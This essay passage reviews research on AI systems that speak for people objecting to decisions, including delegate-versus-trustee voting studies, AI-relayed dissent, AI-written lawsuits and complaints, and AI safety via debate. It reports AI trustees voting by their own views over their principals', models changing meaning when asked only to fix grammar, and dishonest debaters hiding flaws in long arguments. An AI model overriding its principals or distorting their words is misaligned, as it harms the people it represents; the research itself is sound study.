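Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when an AI makes the judgement. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies. Four models then voted on behalf of these people on contested policies, such as immigration, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. As a delegate, each model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and chose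 the vote with the higher total.

One version of the trustee gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. It then added them up as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ is the score for the next five, and so on. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At 1 every period counts equally, and at lower values later periods count for less.

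Suppose a trustee is voting on the reservoir for the resident. It scores "no" at 60 in every period. It scores "yes" at 20 for the first five years, while the family grieves, and at 70 afterwards, when everyone has a better water supply. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 370 to 360. With α at 0.5, "no" wins by about 118 to 88. The trustee that gives later periods full weight therefore votes to flood the graves, relying on the model's uncertain prediction that the family's grief will pass.

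The study found this kind of drift on the contested policies. The researchers first asked each model for its own view, with no voter in mind. GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% of the time when it acted as a trustee giving most weight to the long term. For the other three models, the match rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. The change was largest for people who disagreed with the models. Across the models, agreement between the votes and the model's own view rose from 19% to 62% for Republican voters and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. A resident with an unusual attachment to a piece of land could expect an AI trustee to overrule them often.

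On the five topics with expert agreement, trustees usually moved towards the experts' position. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit of trustees. But every model already agreed with the experts on all five topics, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were following the evidence or just their own opinions. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the delegate had understood them or the trustee had served them well. The larger models generally changed their votes more than the smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

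Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, suggest a middle course for small investors. Their AI would at first vote as the investor would, and later as the investor would with more time and knowledge. The resident's advocate could tell them that a lower dam is possible, which they might well prefer, and ask what they want instead of guessing. It can use its own judgement when it advises the resident in private and act as a delegate when it addresses the ruler, much as a lawyer advises a client but lets the client set the goals of the case.

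### An AI on the junior's side

Some people are present when a decision is made but are afraid to disagree. Soohwan Lee and colleagues in South Korea studied this in online chats between three "seniors" and one "junior". *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes their first experiment, in which 48 people in 12 groups chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The instructions nudged seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors had a say in the junior's pay. In one of the two tasks, an AI questioned the majority view about every eight messages.

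The juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale, and the seniors were more satisfied too. The juniors' psychological safety, meaning how free they felt to disagree, rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. This AI made its own arguments rather than speaking for the junior.

In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a version closer to an advocate. The junior member could send the AI a private message, which it would reword and post as its own opinion, so others could hear the objection without learning who made it.

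Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested both versions with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group did one task without AI and one with either version. The relaying AI also posted its own counterarguments, so that seniors could not tell which messages came from the junior, and only the junior knew that it relayed anything. These are the juniors' average ratings out of 7:

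| Junior's rating | No AI | AI makes its own arguments | AI also relays the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI that spoke for the juniors made them feel worse. They had expected the group to take their views more seriously, but the seniors often dismissed the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A junior lost nothing when seniors ignored the AI's own argument, but when they ignored one it had relayed, the junior watched their own idea fail and got no credit for raising it. Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, which made it less credible.

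Neither version did much to change whose preference prevailed. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that about 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference across all conditions. This figure shows that juniors seldom prevailed, but not that the groups made mistakes, because the study did not treat any choice as correct.

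Only 12 juniors used each version, and their opinions came from a script for an invented job. The two experiments are probably not independent. The juniors' psychological safety scores with the AI that made its own arguments have the same average and spread in both papers, which suggests that the larger study includes the first 12 groups. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the speaker's identity might help more where open dissent brings severe punishment. It would do little for the resident, because an objection about one family's graves identifies the family.

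### Why sincerity matters to listeners

Older research helps explain why the seniors ignored the AI. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment on compensation for an injured person. The participants all favoured a low award, then read messages making identical arguments for a high one. Some believed that the writer sincerely held this view, and others that the experimenter had asked the writer to play devil's advocate. Those who believed the writer was sincere went on to consider both sides, while the others mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right.

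*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew believed the assigned position, one it knew did not, and one whose beliefs it did not know. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions to a management problem, even though one devil's advocate was known to believe the position. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found that among 201 employees and managers, real disagreement within a group did more than devil's advocacy to stop people from looking only for information that supported their favourite option.

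An AI might make a better devil's advocate than a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that people often argue weakly for views they don't hold, and cites an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved group decisions under the right conditions. But weak arguing can't explain Nemeth's results, because every dissenter used the same script. The difference was in why listeners thought the dissenter was speaking, and better arguments from an AI would not necessarily change that.

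The advocate would have an assigned role, but the resident it speaks for would be sincere. None of these experiments tested an AI that openly represents a named person who is there to confirm the objection. Such an AI would probably work better with human judges or neighbours than an AI speaking alone. A superintelligent ruler might not think any harder because an objector is sincere, but the sincerity would still be informative, since a family that means what it says may refuse to leave.

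### Whose objection is it after a rewrite?

Several juniors in the Korean study were uneasy about the AI's version of their views. One found it too formal. Another wondered, if the AI's words changed the decision, "is that my responsibility or its responsibility?"

People may not notice how much a rewrite has changed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on the AI than among people who had no AI. These heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, yet they were just as satisfied with the result. People chose how much to use the AI, so some heavy users may have had no strong opinion to begin with.

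A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem. They had AI models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars, written by students in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and tended to change it in the same direction. They sometimes did so even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready for them. The AI's grammar edit reversed the comparison and said that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently, which turned an objection into advice on how to proceed. An AI could change the resident's objection in the same way, from "do not flood the graves" to "do not flood the graves until the family has had time to move them".

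The models also cut pronouns by roughly half and used fewer arguments from personal experience. Such edits would remove from a resident's objection what the resident knows and the ruler may not. People who used the AI only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who didn't use it, so the resident might do better to write the first draft and let the advocate check the facts.

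Sometimes the advocate finds a better argument than the resident's. Suppose it discovers that the reservoir would leak because the rock beneath the valley is porous. If this is true, it could correct the decision no matter who thought of it. But the resident objected to flooding the graves, and the ruler could line the reservoir with clay, consider the matter closed, and still flood them. The advocate should therefore present the leak as an additional argument and the graves as a separate objection that needs its own answer.

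The resident's approval offers some protection, especially if it is given before the advocate speaks. On Habermolt, users usually see their agent's messages only after it has posted them. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people preview, edit and approve each message before the AI posts it. This would also give the advocate some authority to speak. As Low and Duys acknowledge, knowing what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them.

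But people can approve a text without seeing what it commits them to, as the case of the satisfied essay writers suggests. One of the Stanford students used a better check, asking his agent what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered. The resident could ask the advocate whether it would accept a lower dam, a new cemetery or a large payment. If the advocate would take the payment and the resident would not, it has misunderstood the objection, even if it has written the objection well.

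## Lawsuits and planning objections written with AI

An advocate can understand an objection, state it well and still fail to change the decision. People already use chatbots to challenge banks, insurers, government agencies and property developers, and some of these institutions keep good records of the results. The chatbots have no official role, and people file the documents themselves. But the records show what objectors gain when good drafting becomes almost free and the same body still decides.

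### More people in court without a lawyer

Americans have had a right to represent themselves in federal civil cases since 1789, but few people used it because a complaint is hard to write. The person filing must explain why the court has authority over the dispute, identify a legal theory and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. A chatbot can help with all of this at little or no cost.

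Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from the financial years 2005 to 2026, excluding cases brought by prisoners. For most of that time, about 11% of cases had someone without a lawyer on at least one side. The share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed. Almost all the growth came from people who were suing.

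The growth was greatest in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the early work is telling a story in the right order. There was almost no growth in patent and securities fraud cases, which need experts and long exchanges of evidence. The resident of the valley could probably write a complaint about the graves with a chatbot's help, but challenging the ruler's forecast of the region's water needs would be much harder.

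The new cases made more work for the courts. Courts log everything that happens in a case, including each motion, reply and order, as docket entries. By the spring of 2025, the average court was recording 158% more entries from the first 180 days of cases without lawyers than it had before AI. This was partly because there were more of these cases and partly because entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Even so, cases took no longer to finish.

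The outcomes changed much less. Shah and Levy sorted the cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome for the person without a lawyer | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Clear win | under 1% | under 1% |

Plaintiffs without lawyers usually lost their cases long before chatbots. A study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* found that they lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is still "very, very, very rare" for them to win.

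But because there were more cases, similar percentages mean that more people got something. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, so many more people also went to the trouble of suing and got nothing.

### Did chatbots cause the rise?

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group without it to compare. They also ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 2 of the 200 from 2023, 7 from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36, or 18%, from the first months of 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, and people without lawyers were underrepresented.

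Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked older reasons for going to court alone. One is that people who fall behind on their credit cards get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. This explanation fits the figures badly, because more debt lawsuits would mean more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896.

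Another of its explanations is more plausible. In 2025 the federal government dropped or weakened many consumer protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, which left people to bring such cases themselves. That would produce more plaintiffs in the kinds of case where the rise occurred. It cannot explain the whole rise, because the share had already reached 14.5% in the financial year ending in September 2024, but it may explain some of the later jump.

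Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and can miss paraphrased AI text. False flags seem to be a minor problem here, because the detector flagged only one complaint from before ChatGPT. If it missed paraphrased text, AI use was even more common than it suggested. AI use may be more common in state courts too. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

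Georgetown Law points out that clear losses fell by six percentage points and settlements rose by three. Dismissals, which usually leave a plaintiff with nothing, rose by the other three. Losses and dismissals together therefore fell from about 79% of cases to 76%. This is a small improvement, and nobody knows whether AI caused it. But Georgetown Law is right that the figures don't show a surge of weaker cases, which one might expect when filing becomes easier.

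### More citations and more dismissals

An average across all cases could hide a benefit to the people who used AI. Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se* (2026), looked for such a benefit in 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, all from civil rights cases or a broad group of other cases based on statutes. The court records don't show who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the high-scoring group includes some that people wrote without AI.

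The main comparison covers complaints that people wrote after ChatGPT's release without using a court's form. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. Yet among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had formally answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%).

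Very few cases reached a clear judgment for either side. Among those that did, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases (3 of 47) and 8.4% of the 333 others. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Many recent cases are still open, and they may end differently from those that finished quickly.

Cohen-Sasson suggests three reasons why complaints that cite more law might do worse. Federal courts look for facts that make a claim plausible, and chatbots are better at supplying citations than at drawing out what happened to a particular person. Chatbots also make drafting easier, so people may file weak cases that nobody would have filed before. Finally, chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade people that a poor case is a good one.

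The study cannot separate these explanations, but they have different consequences for an advocate. If chatbots bring in new cases, the higher dismissal rate doesn't mean that AI harmed anybody's chances, because those people would otherwise not have sued. Some evidence supports this explanation, since 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. If chatbots leave out the facts, an advocate needs to interview its principal better, because a judge could do little with a complaint about the valley that cites twelve cases on burial rights but doesn't give the location of the graves. If chatbots flatter people, an advocate needs to be willing to tell its principal when they have no case.

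Cohen-Sasson says people have so far gained "access to drafting" rather than access to a remedy. That drafting access has some value even for people who lose, because a court has registered their grievance.

### Where polish does help

The evidence on consumer complaints is more encouraging. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined 1,134,512 complaints about financial firms that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. By March 2024, a detector classed 9.8% of new complaints as probably written with AI. Firms gave money or some other relief in response to 49.3% of complaints probably written with AI, compared with 39.9% of those probably written by a person alone.

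People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so AI might not have caused the 9.4-point gap. Shin and colleagues addressed this using two facts about each complainant's neighbourhood: how many households had internet access and how many spoke a language other than English. Both predicted who would use AI, but before ChatGPT existed, neither predicted who would get relief. If these facts affect relief only through AI use, they isolate AI's own effect, which came to 6.9 percentage points. That assumption is reasonable, although nobody can test it fully.

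They also ran three experiments in which a total of 1,010 people rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each complaint was either the original or a version ChatGPT had edited to be clearer, more coherent or more professional, with the facts unchanged. Editing raised the average rating by about 0.3 points in two experiments and by 0.17 in the third, where the two versions were equally long. These are small effects on hypothetical decisions, but most participants had worked in finance, and the results agree with those from the real complaints.

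AI may be helping with banks and not with judges because a bank can refund a fee whenever it likes, and perhaps a clear letter is enough to persuade a busy employee. A judge has to apply rules on jurisdiction and evidence, usually after hearing from an opponent. The data on complaints to banks end in March 2024, when polished letters were still fairly unusual, and firms may since have learned to discount them.

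The experiments also leave open whether editing leads to better decisions or only to more successful complaints. If complaints with the same facts win more money when they are better written, then either the plain letters were getting too little or the polished ones are getting too much. Editing corrects a mistake only if the plain letter deserved to succeed, and Shin and colleagues did not try to establish which complaints were justified.

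Writing style may matter less when an AI handles complaints. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite complaints to the same US agency in 36 styles, imitating writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version. On a fresh set of complaints, the average differences in how often groups got money never exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changes of style.

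Style could still affect individuals. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the social group being imitated. Priest tested ordinary commercial models, and a superintelligence could behave differently. But if the ruler reads complaints at all like those models do, the resident's advocate should focus much more on finding and documenting the graves than on writing elegant prose.

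### The objections nobody makes

AI might do more good by increasing the number of objections than by improving each one. In a simple form:

corrected decisions = wrong decisions × share that people challenge × share of those challenges that succeed

Few Americans appeal when a health insurer refuses a claim. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance that people buy through a federal website. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed fewer than 1% of these refusals. Insurers upheld their decision in 66% of appeals. Patients can sometimes then appeal to an independent reviewer, but only 40% of people in a KFF survey believed they had a right to an outside appeal.

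A falling success rate, as in Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints, is compatible with AI doing a lot of good. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. If patients challenge 10 refusals and win half, the insurer corrects 5 mistakes. If AI makes appeals so easy that patients challenge 200 and win only a quarter, the insurer corrects 50, and ten times as many people get their treatment paid for.

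Direct evidence on AI-written appeals is poor. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services, reports that one firm claims to win more than 80% of the appeals it generates and another claims 70% to 75%. It advises treating both figures as marketing. The firms may take on only promising cases. Success rates can also be high without AI. According to IntuitionLabs, about 81% of appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage, a programme of private insurance for older people, where patients appeal only 11.5% of refusals.

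A good appeal still depends on what the patient knows. Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026) describes Bryan Kopsick, a 30-year-old with Crohn's disease whose new insurer wanted him to try cheaper drugs than the one he had taken since he was 12. That drug had worked for 18 years, which is a stronger argument for his appeal than anything a chatbot could add.

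### Planning objections for £45

In England, anyone can comment on a planning application. The local council decides, and it may consider only planning matters such as traffic, design and local policy. The effect on a neighbour's house price doesn't count. Developers can pay professionals to write in these terms, while most neighbours have to work them out alone.

A website called Objector now uses AI to write planning objections for people. According to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, users upload an application and get objections based on planning policy within minutes. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reports that the site ranks the possible objections by likely impact. If it finds valid grounds, users can pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, speeches and a video. Other people use ChatGPT. IHBC, a professional body for building conservation,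 quotes a Guardian report that campaigners on Facebook have encouraged their supporters to do so.

There is no good evidence yet on whether AI-written objections lead councils to refuse more applications. The Planning Advisory Service, which advises English councils, says in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* that some AI-written comments are too long and some cite policies or court cases that don't exist. The guidelines address chatbots directly, telling them to say when they can't confirm a policy, to separate facts from opinions, and to keep most comments on planning applications to between 800 and 1,000 words.

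They also tell chatbots to leave out anything the council can't consider. A good adviser would do the same, but it can change the objection. A neighbour who mainly fears for the value of their house may send a letter about traffic. The council might then require a new junction and approve the building without addressing the neighbour's main fear. The resident of the valley would face the same difficulty if the ruler's rules protected registered cemeteries but ignored unmarked graves. The advocate would need to find an argument that the rules allow, and also say openly that the rules leave out what matters most to the family.

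### When one AI writes and another condenses

Councils have begun to use AI to read what people send them. Researchers at the University of Liverpool built a tool called PlanAI and tried it with planners in the Cambridge area. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that the planners had spent over 60 hours logging and summarising 320 submissions to three consultations. Writing the summaries took about 18.5 of those hours, and PlanAI wrote them, along with an overall report, in 16 minutes. The project team noticed no difference in quality. Planners would still read every submission before making decisions.

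Five more planning authorities then tried the tool. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post by the English housing ministry, reports a time saving of around 90%, although preparing the data and getting usable results took some authorities two to three weeks. In Greenwich, the tool linked some comments to the wrong policies. Some early reports did not show whether many people or a few had raised an issue. In a later consultation in the Cambridge area, people could ask for a human to analyse their response instead, and about 5% did.

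One AI can now expand a sentence into a thousand words, and another can reduce them to a sentence again. Suppose a resident tells a chatbot, "My mother's grave is by the old mill and it isn't on your map." The chatbot adds three pages about heritage policy. In the ruler's summary, this becomes a note that some respondents were concerned about heritage. The summary omits the grave and its location, so nobody can use it to correct the map.

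Priest provides some evidence that a second AI can restate a complaint without losing the facts. In one test, an AI rewrote every complaint in a single plain style before another AI decided it. Changes to the facts still had 96% to 102% of their original effect on one of the systems, and most of the gap between educated and less educated writing styles disappeared. But two AI auditors that checked a sample of the study's rewrites flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of them as changing a fact in a way that mattered. A summary will probably lose more, because it has to leave things out, while these rewrites were supposed to keep everything.

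Losses also compound. If the chatbot keeps the detail about the mill 90% of the time and the summary does too, it reaches the decision-maker only 81% of the time. Details that only one person mentions are most at risk, while a complaint about traffic will survive because hundreds of people make it. But the council probably knows about the traffic already, so the details most likely to be lost are more useful for correcting its mistakes.

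A council could measure how often facts in objection letters get lost by picking 50 letters that each contain a checkable fact and looking for those facts in the final report. It could also ask its AI to summarize opinions and list every factual claim with a link to the original letter. Objectors can help by putting the most important sentence first and keeping their letters short.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

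An official who can't read every letter may be tempted to count them, which rewards people who send fake ones. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies paid for a pro-repeal campaign that submitted about 8.5 million of these, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to send another 7.7 million under invented names.

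None of this required modern AI, but AI can remove one of the clues by wording every letter differently. The Los Angeles Times has reported that an AI-based service generated more than 20,000 emails to the regional air-quality agency in a campaign against proposed limits on gas heaters in southern California. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had written nothing.

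The damage depends on how the official uses the comments. A true statement about where the graves are is useful whoever sent it, because somebody can go and look, but a claim that 10,000 families oppose the reservoir is useless if one person invented them. Someone could also forge a letter in the resident's family's name welcoming the reservoir. An advocate with a verified identity, acting for a principal who can confirm each message, would prevent this. But people could then no longer object anonymously, which matters if they fear the authority they are criticising.

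### How institutions cope with the volume

When AI-written stories flooded the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld in 2023, it stopped taking submissions for a while. Courts and councils can't do that, so some set limits instead. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). PAS's word limits serve a similar purpose, and PAS also tells chatbots not to produce automated mass submissions.

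Other institutions sort cases early so that the simple ones take less time. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to junior judges or even to a new lower court that relies mostly on AI. They note that current guidance forbids federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, so judges haven't sped up as the people filing have. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defence lawyers recommend that companies assess every such claim early to control costs.

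Each of these methods can harm somebody with an unusual but sound objection. A word limit favours points that are quick to explain, and early sorting favours cases that look like earlier successful ones. Banning AI would be worse for many people. New York has guaranteed free lawyers to poor tenants facing eviction since 2017, but a legal aid lawyer quoted by The Decoder says up to half of those affected still come to court without one. Without a chatbot, they would often have no help. Georgetown Law adds that it is unfair to treat such people as the burden when companies and their lawyers are also filing more.

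Shah and Levy also fear an arms race, in which each side uses AI to file more documents because the other side does. The extra documents would take up the court's time without settling more disputes.

### A ruler with unlimited time to read

A superintelligent ruler would have no backlog. It could read all 22 million comments in full, so it would not need word limits, early sorting or a summary that leaves out the grave by the mill. It could check every citation and recognise an invented court case as it read. It could also answer each person separately, saying which of their facts it had accepted and what difference those facts had made.

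A superintelligent ruler could not tell from the text of an objection alone whether a real person was behind it. To find out how many families would refuse to leave a valley, it would also need to verify who they were. The effort of writing used to be a rough sign of how much people cared, since few would spend a weekend on a letter about something trivial. Letters written with AI can take little effort, so the ruler could not judge from them how much people cared, however carefully it read them.

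A ruler that could read every objection could still reject a good one, because it would be judging its own decision. The judges in Shah and Levy's cases have to follow the law, and a higher court can overrule them. Kopsick's insurer may have to answer to an outside reviewer.

A ruler that could read without limit would also deprive objectors of leverage. Answering a lawsuit costs a company money, and many companies would rather pay a small settlement than a large legal bill. This may be part of why more than 900 people without lawyers now settle each quarter, although the court records don't show why defendants agreed. A planning objection can likewise delay a developer by months. Objectors have this leverage only because reading and replying take time and money. If every family in the valley filed a thousand pages, the ruler could answer them all the same afternoon and start filling the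 reservoir the next morning.

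## AI debate before a judge who knows less than either side

A sound objection might fare better if people, rather than the ruler, made the final decision. The ruler would argue for the reservoir, the resident's advocate would argue against it, and a panel of ordinary people who know much less than either side would choose between them. Researchers call this procedure AI debate and have studied it since 2018, mostly as a way to train AI systems on work that people can't check unaided.

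### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a zero-sum game for two AIs of about equal strength. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, the first AI might suggest Alaska and the second Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports, but can now make a better choice.

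The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, telling the truth is an AI's best strategy for winning, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test by experiment, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

They also showed how far debate could extend a judge's reach in theory. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out, with a yes or no answer. Working alone, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) gives the answer. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form

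∃x H(q, x)

which means that some argument x passes the check. With an opponent as well, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some argument x passes the check whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another layer. If longer questions can have longer debates, the judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Go gives a feel for how this works. A beginner can't tell whether an expert's move is good, but can count the score after two experts have played the game out.

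This result assumes optimal play, so neither debater ever misses its best move.

### A case with 1,024 steps

Suppose the ruler's case for the reservoir is a chain of 1,024 steps that starts with rainfall records and ends with the conclusion that the valley is the best site. Every step must hold for the conclusion to follow. The only false one is step 700, the claim that nobody is buried below the planned waterline.

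If an argument has 1,024 steps and one contains a mistake, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. A judge who checks 512 steps at random would still miss it half the time.

An advocate that knows where the mistake is can lead the judge to it. The ruler first states what it had established by step 512. The advocate accepts this, so the dispute must concern steps 513 to 1,024. The ruler then states its result at step 768, which the advocate rejects, leaving steps 513 to 768. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute. After ten rounds the two sides disagree only about step 700, and the judge can send somebody to look for graves. A chain of a million steps would take only 20 rounds.

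The ruler has to commit to its case in advance, or it could change its story in response to the advocate's challenges. Irving and colleagues found that commitment helped in a small experiment where the judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false answer at the start, and 74.4% if the liar did not.

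The two sides must also not secretly cooperate, and they must be about equally capable. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater that is too strong may tell lies the other cannot refute. Developers can avoid this in training by having one model play both sides, but the resident would need an advocate as capable as the ruler. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal workings, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute before a judge.

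### Errors that nobody can locate

Sometimes an advocate knows that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step. *Debate update* describes how this happened in 2020, when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

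The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a reasonable-sounding claim with about a 50% chance of being true, then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has gathered enough false claims to prove almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody knew how to factor, though a quick test shows it is not prime. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They had no such remedy for the physics arguments, which looked much like honest ones.

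In the valley, the advocate might suspect the ruler's forecast because three similar dams nearby have all performed worse than expected. If it can't find the false step, it has to guess which half of the argument contains that step at each halving. Its chance of guessing correctly all ten times is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which is no better than the judge's chance of picking the false step at random.

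The ruler may say that its case for the dam is long but sound, while the advocate says it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge would hear the same exchange whether the ruler or the advocate was the honest one. If the judge stops the dam whenever an advocate suspects a mistake, an advocate can block any dam by claiming to suspect one. But if the judge insists on seeing the mistake, a ruler can win with a flawed case by making it long and complicated enough to hide the mistake.

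### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The 2018 result allowed the debaters practically unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against a liar with far more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which would be impractical for very large cases.

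*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. One side, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then choose a claim whose estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

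If the ruler were the prover, the advocate could give each of the 1,024 steps a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The ruler would gain almost nothing by picking a step and showing that it is true, because the advocate would already have called that step 99.9% likely.

This method works only if the advocate has computing power comparable to the ruler's. It also rejects arguments that depend on every detail being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

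probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A conclusion that rests on two-thirds of the studies in a field has a ρ of 4. For the ruler's chain, ρ is 1,024, so a doubt of about 0.1% over each step is enough to put the whole conclusion in doubt. The first version of the paper defined this kind of stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects the error.

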